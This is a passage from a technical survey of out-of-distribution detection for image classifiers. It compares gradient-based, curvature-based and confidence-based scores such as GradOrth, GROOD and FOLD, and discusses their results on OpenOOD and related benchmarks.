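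Based on this theory, Kim and Kim recommend training on embeddings instead of raw data and basing the initialization on a moving average of the weights. They report that these changes improved existing methods on ADBench, a collection of outlier detection datasets. Their proof covers only a simplified autoencoder, though other researchers have observed the effect in VAEs and normalizing flows.

### Representation Edit Distance

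Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes measuring how much a model changes by the time it has fully adapted to something new. The starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. Ideally, the score would be the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into the new one, divided by the complexity of the new one. No general method can compute these lengths, so Alspector approximates them with the sizes of compressed models:

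$$\mathrm{RED} = \frac{C_{\text{post}} - C_{\text{pre}}}{C_{\text{post}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the compressed size of a near-optimal model for the old training data, and $C_{\text{post}}$ is the compressed size of a model that also performs well enough in the new situation, for example by classifying 90% of cases correctly. If the compressed size grows from 80 to 100 megabytes, the score is 0.2.

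Comparing compressed sizes before and after learning makes sense for a knowledge graph, a network of facts that grows as it gains entities and relations. It works less well for a neural network, whose number of weights usually stays the same. The two compressed sizes could be almost equal, giving a score near zero, even if every weight had changed.

Another measure that Alspector describes, the normalized compression distance, avoids this problem by compressing the two models together. Let $Z_{\text{old}}$ and $Z_{\text{new}}$ be the compressed sizes of the two models, and $Z_{\text{both}}$ the compressed size of the two joined end to end. The distance is

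$$\frac{Z_{\text{both}} - \min(Z_{\text{old}}, Z_{\text{new}})}{\max(Z_{\text{old}}, Z_{\text{new}})}$$

If each network compresses to 100 megabytes and the two together compress to 110, the distance is 0.1. But two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so a large distance does not always mean the network has learned something different.

The score also depends on the task. Alspector's example is the coronavirus that caused the 2020 pandemic. Knowing that it was infectious was enough to recommend quarantine and handwashing, but developing a vaccine required knowing its molecular structure. The same virus therefore calls for a small edit for the first task and a large one for the second. OOD benchmarks, by contrast, define novelty by where the data come from. Alspector gives only illustrative examples and leaves experimental tests to future work.

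### What a deployed detector would need

VoG needs checkpoints, which people who download a pretrained network often do not have. Storing them is rarely a problem, since each checkpoint of a 50-layer residual network, with about 25 million weights, takes up about 100 megabytes. With three checkpoints, scoring an image takes three forward and three backward passes. The detector also needs the mean and standard deviation of $V$ for each class, but no label for the new image.

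Prediction depth needs no checkpoints and no label for the new image, but it needs the labeled training data. In the usual 18-layer network for CIFAR images, each early block outputs 65,536 numbers per image. Storing these for 50,000 training images at full precision takes about 13 gigabytes per block without compression. The score is also coarse because it can take only 11 values, one for each probe: at the input, after the first normalization, after each of eight blocks and at the output. Many images therefore tie, and a threshold may not accept exactly 95% of ID inputs. Averaging over several networks, as Baldock and colleagues often did, gives finer scores but multiplies the computation.

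Representation Edit Distance can't flag an input when it arrives, because the model must first learn the new material well enough to reach the required performance. For a classifier, this usually takes many labeled examples, and by then somebody has already recognized that the material is new.

Methods based on inlier memorization need no labels, but the unusual inputs must be in the training data. Someone could collect new inputs for a week and train a fresh autoencoder on old and new data together. They would have to decide when to stop training without knowing the share of outliers or the layout of the clusters, both of which affect when the loss separates outliers from inliers. The unusual inputs must also be rare and unlike one another. If a relocated camera produced hundreds of similar pictures, they would form a cluster, and the autoencoder might learn them almost as quickly as the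 familiar ones. By contrast, Dauncey and colleagues' method, which adds up gradients, works better when the OOD images resemble each other.

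## Gradient direction and the curvature of the loss

Adding up the gradients of several similar images works because those gradients point in similar directions. Most gradient scores use only the gradient's length. Some newer methods also use its direction, and others use the curvature of the loss, which determines how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

### What the length leaves out

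Suppose a network has two weights and a training image has the gradient $(3, 0)$. Three new images have the gradients $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(-3, 0)$. All three gradients have length 3, so one step on any of these images with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers its loss by about 0.09.

If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, a small step on $x$ changes the loss on another image $x'$ by about $-\eta\, g(x) \cdot g(x')$. A step on the first new image therefore lowers the loss on the training image by 0.09, because fitting both images requires the same change to the weights. A step on the second leaves the loss unchanged, because it changes a weight that the training image does not constrain. A step on the third raises the loss by 0.09, because it conflicts with what the network has learned.

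The last layer's gradient is the outer product of the output error $e$ (the predicted probabilities minus the target) and the features $h$, so the inner product of the gradients for two inputs is $(e \cdot e')(h \cdot h')$, where primes mark the second input. The gradient's direction therefore adds information that its length, which GradNorm uses, lacks. All of this information comes from the features and the prediction, and only the gradients of earlier layers can add more.

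### Projecting gradients onto the training directions

The projection method of Wu and colleagues starts from the gradient of the energy with respect to all the weights, $-\sum_k p_k \nabla_\theta f_k$, which requires no stand-in label. It subtracts the average gradient of the training data and rescales each entry by its typical variation across that data. It then projects the result onto the typical directions of the training gradients and passes the projection to an existing detector.

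When the network is certain of class $c$, the energy gradient is close to $-\nabla_\theta f_c$ instead of zero, so it still has a usable direction. However, the energy gradient does not measure the effort of fitting a label.

Wu and colleagues find the typical directions in two ways. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training gradients vary most. The other method, which needs less computation, uses the average gradient of each class, because images of the same class tend to have similar gradients. One test measured how much of a test image's gradient the projection lost. With ten directions, the lost part was 68% as long as the full gradient for class averages and 62% for principal components. With 200 principal components, it was 8%.

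On ImageNet, using the projected gradients raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.919 for the maximum softmax probability and from 0.853 to 0.881 for the distance to the nearest training images. The first gain may come partly from an additional linear network, which was needed to turn projected gradients into class outputs. For the Mahalanobis score, AUROC fell from 0.641 to 0.493, possibly because the projection removes whatever is unusual about an OOD gradient. A gradient perpendicular to all the chosen directions projects to zero, and zero may be close to the projected training data.

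Storing the average direction for each of a thousand classes takes about 100 gigabytes of memory for a 50-layer residual network. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the averages among several graphics processors.

*GradPCA* (2025) explains theoretically why a few directions are enough. The neural tangent kernel is a matrix of inner products between the gradients of a network's outputs on different inputs. In a well-trained classifier, this matrix becomes aligned with the classes, so the gradients lie mostly along a few directions. The paper acknowledges that its detector assumes this structure separates ID from OOD inputs, that its memory use grows with the number of classes, and that it applies only to classification.

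### GradOrth

Restricting the projection to the last layer makes it much cheaper. Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, proceed as follows:

1. Collect the penultimate features of a few training images, ten per class for ImageNet or five per class for CIFAR.
2. Find the smallest set of principal directions that accounts for 97% of the squared length of these features.
3. For a new image, project the last layer's gradient onto these directions and measure its L2 length. A high value indicates a familiar image.

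If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the chosen directions, the score is

$$\lVert e\, h^\top P \rVert_2 = \lVert e \rVert_2 \, \lVert P h \rVert_2$$

The projection acts only on the features. With a uniform target, the score is the L2 version of GradNorm, computed after removing the feature components outside the training directions. Removing them lowers the score by 29% for an image with half of its squared feature length outside those directions, and by less than 2% for a typical training image.

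In the 2023 results for a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, GradOrth's FPR95 was 11.0% on iNaturalist, 19.6% on SUN, 33.7% on Places and 11.2% on Textures. These values average 18.9%, but the paper reports 18.57%. The best competitor was ASH, which removes small activations and adjusts the rest. It averaged 22.7%, and GradNorm averaged 40.3%.

GradOrth outperforms GradNorm by a surprisingly large margin given how similar their formulas are. Behpour and colleagues found that the L2 norm worked best for GradOrth, whereas Huang and colleagues had found it far worse than L1 for GradNorm. If both results are right, most of GradOrth's gain must come from removing the unusual components of OOD features. A detector could measure those components directly, without a gradient. The CIFAR tests left out near-OOD images.

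### Gradients with respect to a prototype

*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo et al., 2023) takes the gradient with respect to an artificial point in feature space, not the network's weights. It represents each of the $C$ classes by the mean of its training features, $\mu_c$, and adds one OOD prototype, $\mu_{\text{ood}}$, built from synthetic mixtures of training data. A softmax over the negative distances from the input's feature vector $h$ to these $C + 1$ points gives the probability of each class and the probability $p_{\text{ood}}$ that the input is OOD.

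They then pretend that the input belongs to one of the known classes and ask how the OOD prototype would have to move to reduce the loss. The gradient is

$$\nabla_{\mu_{\text{ood}}} L = p_{\text{ood}}(h)\, \frac{h - \mu_{\text{ood}}}{\lVert h - \mu_{\text{ood}} \rVert_2}$$

The gradient is the same whichever known class is used as the label, so the method avoids the problem of choosing a stand-in label. The gradient's length is the OOD probability, and it points from the prototype to the input. The score is the distance from this gradient to the nearest gradient of a training image.

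The gradient's direction has a large effect on the score only if the prototype is close enough to the training data that some training images have a substantial OOD probability. If all the training images have an OOD probability of at most 0.02, their gradients lie within 0.02 of zero, so a new input with an OOD probability of 0.6 has a score between 0.58 and 0.62 whatever its gradient's direction. ElAraby and colleagues report that the method beats established baselines, particularly on ImageNet. However, it measures the adjustment of a reference point rather than how much the network would have to learn.

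### Gradient Short-Circuit

*Gradient Short-Circuit* uses a gradient to edit the features before computing an ordinary score. The paper reports that around a familiar image, the directions that would strengthen the predicted class are consistent, while around an OOD image they conflict. It also assumes that an OOD image's confidence rests on a few features, so that removing them should lower its confidence more. The method needs no training data apart from what is required to choose a threshold:

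1. Run the image through the network and find the predicted class $c$.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit $f_c$ with respect to the features.
3. Set the 5% of features with the largest absolute gradients to zero.
4. Estimate the new logits without running the later layers again. If $\Delta h$ is the change in the features, the estimate is $f_k + \nabla_h f_k \cdot \Delta h$.
5. Compute the energy from the new logits.

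Suppose a familiar image and an OOD image both have a logit of 10 for the predicted class. If the removed features contributed 1 to the familiar image's logit and 6 to the OOD image's, the logits become 9 and 4, and the energies now differ.

For convolutional networks, the method edits the penultimate features $h$. These feed directly into a linear layer, so $f_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. The gradient of $f_c$ with respect to $h$ is $w_c$, which is the same for every image that the network assigns to class $c$. The method therefore removes a fixed set of features for each class, the estimate in step 4 is exact, and no backward pass is needed. Any conflict between gradient directions within a class would have to appear in an earlier layer.

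For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports an average FPR95 of 23.2% and an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 28.3% and 0.925 for the best competitor. But its comparison of editing rules lists 25.75% and 0.930 for what appears to be the same setting. The approximation reduced computing time from 3.8 times that of an ordinary prediction to 2.0 times.

The ImageNet comparison is unreliable. Many baseline results, and the method's own results on Textures, are identical for the 50-layer residual network and MobileNetV2, a much smaller network. For ReAct, which clips unusually large features, the paper lists an FPR95 of 42.4% on iNaturalist with the residual network, while Behpour and colleagues list 20.4%.

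### From weight sensitivity to predictive uncertainty

A direction in weight space matters more if the training data constrain it less. The Laplace approximation, a standard statistical method, measures this constraint using the curvature of the training loss. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights and $H$ the Hessian of the total training loss, including any penalty on large weights. Near a minimum, the loss rises by about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta$ when the weights move by $\Delta\theta$. Treating weights with a lower loss as more plausible gives a Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. This distribution is wider in directions where the loss curves less.

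For small changes, a network output $f(x)$ changes by $\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \Delta\theta$, so its variance under this distribution is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] \approx \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f(x)$$

In the earlier two-feature example, each of the 1,000 training examples adds 0.25 to the curvature for the first feature and nothing to the curvature for the second. A penalty adds 1 in each direction, so the curvatures are 251 and 1. The variance of the difference between the two logits is then 0.004 for the familiar input and 1 for the novel one. Both inputs still receive a 50% prediction, but the 95% range for the probability of class A is about 47% to 53% for the familiar input and 12% to 88% for the novel one.

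Averaging predictions over plausible weights can also correct overconfidence. Suppose the cat-and-dog network assigns a 99% probability to a pizza being a cat, and the difference between its logits has a variance of 20 across those weights. Averaging lowers the probability to about 82%, by a standard approximation.

Laplace uncertainty is closely related to the regret from refitting. The expected change in the prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about $\frac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}F(x))$, where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information for the input. This is half the first-order approximation to the pNML regret if the new point has the same weight as each training example.

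The main obstacle, as with influence functions, is the size of $H$, which would take up 2.5 million gigabytes for a network with 25 million weights. Common approximations keep only the diagonal, treat layers separately or use only the last layer.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite two earlier methods that make curvature more practical. Local ensembles, by Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, measure how much a prediction depends on directions in which the training loss is nearly flat. Sketching curvature, by Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, compresses the curvature information from the training data into a small number of directions. If $u_i$ are the $m$ steepest directions, $\lambda_i$ their curvatures and $\tau$ the curvature added by the penalty, then with $g = \nabla_\theta f(x)$ the variance becomes

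$$g^\top H^{-1} g \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\lVert g \rVert^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}\,(u_i \cdot g)^2\right)$$

The sum removes the part of the gradient that the training data constrain, and the rest counts as uncertainty. Storing 50 directions for 25 million weights takes about 5 gigabytes, and each new input still needs at least one backward pass.

### Measuring curvature on new inputs

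Park and colleagues use a different Hessian, that of the loss on the new inputs. It measures how sensitive that loss is to changes in the weights, rather than how tightly the training data constrain the weights. They estimated its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. They avoided storing the matrix by multiplying the Hessian by selected vectors. The table gives the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the average loss over each group of datasets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

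| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The far-OOD value for ImageNet-200 appears to leave out iNaturalist. Including it gives an average of 1,627.

These eigenvalues partly reflect how similar the images in a dataset are to each other. Suppose the loss on each of two images has curvature 10 in the same direction and none in any perpendicular direction. The Hessian of their average loss then has a largest eigenvalue of 10. If the loss on each image instead curves in a direction perpendicular to the other's, the largest eigenvalue is 5, although the curvature for each image is still 10. The trace is 10 in both cases, so it is a better guide to the curvature for individual images.

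The trace differs less between near-OOD and far-OOD images than the largest eigenvalue does. For the CIFAR-10 network, the largest eigenvalue was five times as high for SVHN house numbers as for Tiny ImageNet (6,978 and 1,398), but the trace was only 16% higher. For the CIFAR-100 network, the trace was 10,578 for ID images, 25,447 for near-OOD images and 26,034 for far-OOD images. The data are therefore clearer evidence of a difference between ID and OOD images than of a steady increase with distance from the training data.

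Part of that difference may also come from the labels. For a label $y$, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla^2_\theta L = F(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{C} (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The second term grows with the error in the prediction. Park and colleagues do not state which labels they gave the OOD images. If they used true labels for ID images and arbitrary ones for OOD images, the labels alone could have widened the gap. They also show histograms of the trace for individual images but no AUROC for it, so the measurements do not show how well the full Hessian would work as a detector.

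### The feature Hessian and confidence

FOLD, the detector that Park and colleagues propose, avoids the full Hessian by measuring curvature with respect to the penultimate features. It uses the function $\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$, which is the negative energy. The cross-entropy loss equals this function minus $f_y$. Because $f_y$ is linear in the features, the loss and the function have the same feature Hessian for any label $y$.

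The first derivative of the function with respect to $h$ is $\bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k$, the average of the class weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. Differentiating again gives

$$\nabla_h^2 \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{f_k} = \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\, w_k w_k^\top - \bar w\, \bar w^\top$$

The trace of $w w^\top$ is $\lVert w \rVert^2$, so the score before normalization is

$$\operatorname{tr}(\nabla_h^2) = \sum_k p_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k \lVert w_j - w_k \rVert^2$$

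This is the variance of the class weight vectors under the network's prediction. Computing it requires only the last layer's weights and the predicted probabilities, not training data or a backward pass.

If all pairs of weight vectors are the same distance $d$ apart, the trace is $\frac{1}{2}d^2(1 - \sum_k p_k^2)$. Up to a constant factor, this is the uncertainty factor in the trace of the Fisher information for the last layer's weights, and it is a confidence score that depends only on the predicted probabilities. In general, the trace lies between the values of this expression with $d$ set to the smallest and largest pairwise distances. It therefore approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty, so FOLD without normalization would accept an image of a pizza as in-distribution if the network confidently classified it as a cat.

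The distances between the classes' weight vectors matter when the network's prediction is uncertain. Suppose the squared distance is 0.4 between cats and dogs and 4 between cats and trucks. An even split between cat and dog then gives a trace of 0.1, while an even split between cat and truck gives 1.0, although the factor $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ is 0.5 in both cases. FOLD therefore treats uncertainty between similar classes as normal, which should help on ImageNet because it has many similar classes.

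Park and colleagues tested the value of this geometry by comparing the feature Hessian with the Hessian with respect to the logits, whose trace is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. Both had an AUROC of 0.925 on CIFAR-10, but the feature Hessian raised it from 0.813 to 0.819 on CIFAR-100, from 0.864 to 0.887 on ImageNet-200 and from 0.841 to 0.857 on ImageNet. So the geometry adds at most about two points, and the rest of the performance comes from confidence.

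The theorem about the feature Hessian also depends on confidence. For two classes with Gaussian features, the expected trace is higher for OOD data if the OOD means lie no farther from the decision boundary than the ID means. The inequality reverses if they lie farther away. With two classes, the trace is a constant times $p(1-p)$, so it ranks inputs exactly as the maximum softmax probability does.

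### Partial normalization

Because large features make predictions more certain, they also push the curvature towards zero. FOLD therefore replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

and computes the trace with respect to $\tilde h$. The formula stays the same except that the probabilities now come from the rescaled features. Suppose an image has a feature length of 25 and logits of 10, 4 and 2, and the last layer has no bias terms. Its highest probability is 99.7% without normalization, 94.5% with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 39.8% with $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 1$ the length of the features no longer has any influence.

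Park and colleagues also applied the normalization to the maximum softmax probability, which lets us separate the effect of normalization from that of curvature. The table gives AUROC and FPR95.

| Normalization | CIFAR-10, maximum softmax | CIFAR-10, FOLD | ImageNet-200, maximum softmax | ImageNet-200, FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 / 37.2% | 0.897 / 51.4% | 0.874 / 43.2% | 0.878 / 44.1% |
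| Partial | 0.919 / 28.2% | 0.924 / 29.2% | 0.883 / 40.6% | 0.887 / 40.2% |
| Full | 0.920 / 27.8% | 0.925 / 29.4% | 0.877 / 40.4% | 0.622 / 88.6% |

On CIFAR-10, normalization accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With the same normalization, FOLD's AUROC is about half a point higher than the maximum softmax probability's, but its FPR95 is slightly worse. On ImageNet-200, when both methods use partial normalization, FOLD leads by less than half a point on each measure.

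Full normalization makes FOLD fail on ImageNet-200, but the maximum softmax probability still works. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of useful information about feature length, but the maximum softmax probability loses that information too. The formula suggests another reason. When the logits are close together, the probabilities are nearly uniform, and the largest one still increases with the gap between the largest logit and the average. The FOLD trace, however, changes to first order by $\sum_k \delta_k \lVert w_k - \bar w \rVert^2$, where $\delta_k = p_k - 1/C$ is small. This depends on whether the more probable classes have weight vectors far from the mean, which need not be related to whether the input is novel.

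### FOLD's results and automatic tuning

The best value of $\alpha$ was near 1 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 for ImageNet. Park and colleagues chose it using a validation set of OOD images, which were separate from the test images but came partly from the same sources. A second version, AutoFOLD, chooses $\alpha$ from ID images alone. It creates an artificial OOD example from each validation image by removing the logit of the correct class. For example, logits of 10, 4 and 2 become 4 and 2, which makes the prediction less certain. AutoFOLD then selects the $\alpha$ that best separates the original images from the artificial examples.

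The table shows averages over the benchmarks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet, each with near-OOD and far-OOD images. FOLD-R and AutoFOLD-R also clip large features, as ReAct does. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. KNN uses the distance to a nearby training image.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
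| Maximum softmax | 0.844 | 48.7% |
| ReAct | 0.863 | 47.7% |
| ViM | 0.855 | 42.4% |
| KNN | 0.862 | 43.2% |
| FOLD | 0.872 | 42.4% |
| FOLD-R | 0.879 | 40.1% |
| AutoFOLD | 0.862 | 43.7% |
| AutoFOLD-R | 0.862 | 42.3% |

The improvements highlighted in the paper are from FOLD-R, which gains 1.63 points in AUROC over ReAct and 2.30 points in FPR95 over ViM. FOLD alone improves AUROC by about one point over the best competitor and matches the best FPR95. On four other networks trained on ImageNet, FOLD's average AUROC was 0.870, against 0.863 for the best competitor. Computing the score took about as long as an ordinary prediction, whereas ViM needed a long setup and KNN also slowed down each prediction.

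Most of the advantage disappears without OOD validation images. AutoFOLD selected a setting as good as the tuned one on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 0.798, against 0.819 for FOLD. The drop came mainly from OOD images that resemble the training data. AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.710 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, but rose from 0.857 to 0.874 with SVHN.

The way AutoFOLD creates its artificial examples may explain this. Removing a logit leaves the features unchanged, so each altered copy has the same feature length as the original. But $\alpha$ controls the influence of feature length, and its best value depends on whether real OOD images have longer or shorter features than ID images. The altered copies contain no information about that difference.

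## Comparison with confidence and density detectors on common benchmarks

Published results for the same detector can differ widely between papers. GradNorm's average FPR95 on the same four OOD datasets for ImageNet was 14 points lower in the GradOrth paper than in the original GradNorm paper, which used a different network. A fair comparison needs the same networks, images and tuning rules for every method. Park and colleagues tested FOLD on OpenOOD, a benchmark that provides these.

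### The OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. For the full ImageNet they used a public 50-layer network.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
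| ImageNet-200, ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 other images from OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images, which its creators selected by hand.

Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from the Tiny Images collection, so a detector gets little help from differences in image processing. Zhang and colleagues also left out the old resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because obvious artifacts make those images too easy to detect. Much of the early evidence for effort scores comes from those versions, including results for Lee and AlRegib's gradient detector, the pNML regret and VoG.

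Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier researchers often tuned them on the test images, which makes results look better than they would be in practice. OpenOOD supplies separate validation images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test sets. The separation is incomplete because Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O each supply both validation and test images.

### AUROC on CIFAR and ImageNet

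The table gives average AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. The FOLD results are from 2026 and the rest are from 2023. Park and colleagues copied their baseline results on these benchmarks from OpenOOD, so the agreement between the two papers does not independently confirm those results.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
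| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.742 |
| KNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 / 0.935 | 0.750 / 0.817 | 0.721 / 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| GradNorm | 0.549 / 0.576 | 0.701 / 0.691 | 0.730 / 0.903 |
| FOLD | 0.906 / 0.934 | 0.807 / 0.826 | 0.784 / 0.906 |
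| FOLD-R | 0.905 / 0.932 | 0.804 / 0.831 | 0.790 / 0.941 |

GradNorm was little better than guessing on CIFAR-10, although Huang and colleagues had reported that it had the best averages there. The network is a likely cause, because OOD images can strongly activate the last block of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. GradNorm was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points in its far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 across the three training runs, compared with 0.4 points for the maximum softmax probability.

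On far-OOD images for ImageNet, GradNorm did about as well as KNN and five points better than the maximum softmax probability. With the smaller network trained on ImageNet-200 and the same far-OOD datasets, its AUROC was 0.843, six points below the 0.901 of the maximum softmax probability. Averaged over the four benchmarks, with equal weight for each dataset within a benchmark, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.723, slightly below the 0.725 of the Mahalanobis score, the weakest baseline in the comparison by Park and colleagues.

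No detector did best on every benchmark. KNN was strong on CIFAR-10, but its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet was lower than that of the maximum softmax probability. ASH did well on ImageNet but badly on CIFAR-10.

The Gram method outperformed the pNML regret in the 2021 comparison but scored poorly on OpenOOD. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC there was 0.587 on near-OOD images and 0.717 on far-OOD images, far below that of the maximum softmax probability. OpenOOD used different networks and datasets, and these tables include no pNML result, so pNML's score might have fallen less than Gram's. But pNML's 2021 lead over simple confidence scores doesn't reliably show that it would lead under OpenOOD's protocol.

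### False positives

The next table gives FPR95, averaged from Park and colleagues' per-dataset results. GradNorm is missing because they left it out and the OpenOOD paper reports only AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 48.2% / 31.7% | 54.8% / 58.7% | 65.7% / 51.4% |
| Energy | 61.3% / 41.7% | 55.6% / 56.6% | 68.6% / 38.4% |
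| Mahalanobis | 49.9% / 32.2% | 83.5% / 72.3% | 85.5% / 62.9% |
| KNN | 34.0% / 24.3% | 61.2% / 53.6% | 70.9% / 34.1% |
| ViM | 44.8% / 25.1% | 62.6% / 50.7% | 71.4% / 24.7% |
| ASH | 86.8% / 79.0% | 65.7% / 59.2% | 63.3% / 19.5% |
| FOLD | 38.4% / 24.9% | 55.6% / 49.6% | 62.8% / 38.7% |
| FOLD-R | 40.0% / 26.0% | 57.2% / 47.2% | 63.1% / 25.2% |

With ImageNet as the training data, every detector in the table accepted more than 60% of near-OOD images. On SSB-hard, the best detector accepted 73.4% of images. None of these methods comes close to reliably rejecting unfamiliar objects that resemble the training classes.

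Energy's early advantage in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 did not appear here. It accepted more OOD images than the maximum softmax probability in both groups, although the AUROCs were close. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-100, no detector in the table had a lower FPR95 than the maximum softmax probability.

FOLD's results are steady but not outstanding. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, it had the same AUROC as KNN and a higher FPR95. On ImageNet, its FPR95 for textures was 49.7%, while ViM's was 10.5%. When Park and colleagues combined FOLD with ASH, the average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.883, compared with 0.887 for ASH alone, so adding the curvature score did not improve the result.

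Changing how a network is trained can improve detection more than changing the score. Training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which includes unrelated images in training, had AUROCs of 0.948 on near-OOD and 0.960 on far-OOD images. Both are higher than those of any detector in the table, but outlier exposure requires retraining and a suitable set of outliers.

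The tables cover few methods that measure effort. Neither paper includes pNML, Lee and AlRegib's detector, ExGrad, REGrad, VoG, GradOrth, GROOD, GradPCA or Gradient Short-Circuit in its main comparison. Likelihood regret and the layer-wise gradient score for generative models are missing too. The detectors in these tables start from a trained classifier, so the only density score included from those described earlier is the Mahalanobis score, which uses the density of features rather than of images.

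### How the ranking changes with the network

Changing only the architecture can change how the detectors rank. Park and colleagues tested four more networks trained on ImageNet. Of the eleven baselines, ASH had the highest AUROC on ResNeXt (0.889) and the lowest on RegNet (0.782), while the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.659 on ResNeXt to 0.883 on RegNet.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied this dependence in an analysis first released in November 2025. They compared 22 scores, including pNML and GradNorm, on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The training datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with labels merged into 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

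They also varied the training method, with five random seeds for each combination of network and method:

- ConfidNet uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and adds an output that estimates the network's confidence.
- The DeVries method mixes the network's prediction with the true label during training.
- Deep Gamblers uses a loss that lets the network hold back part of its bet instead of committing it all to classes.

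The OOD images came from iSUN, two versions of LSUN, SVHN, Places365 and Textures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted these datasets into near, mid and far using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. All six show scenes, digits or textures, and OpenOOD uses three of them and counts all three as far-OOD for CIFAR. "Near" therefore means only nearest among the six, and the results are weak evidence about detecting unfamiliar objects. The six also include the resized LSUN images, which OpenOOD leaves out.

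The analysis ranked scores by the area under a risk–coverage curve instead of AUROC. The curve tracks the errors among accepted inputs as a system accepts the 10% that look most familiar, then 20%, and so on. An accepted OOD image counts as an error, and a smaller area is better. Statistical tests then identified the scores indistinguishable from the best one in each setting. The table lists the scores that appeared most prominently in these top groups.

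| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Vision transformer | PCA reconstruction error, ViM, pNML, NNGuide, maximum logit, Mahalanobis++ | Kernel PCA reconstruction error | pNML, residual, ViM, with GradNorm for Tiny ImageNet |

CTM uses the position of the features relative to the class means, fDBD relative to the decision boundaries, and NNGuide relative to the training images. The residual and the reconstruction errors measure how much of the feature vector lies outside the main structure of the training features.

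pNML's place beside the residual and ViM makes sense, because its leverage term responds most to the same directions that residual scores measure. On these transformers, the regret may have worked as another way of detecting unusual feature directions.

GradNorm reached the top group in only one setting, but in four after Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected each image's features onto the main directions of its predicted class before scoring. GradOrth makes a similar change but uses the same directions for all classes.

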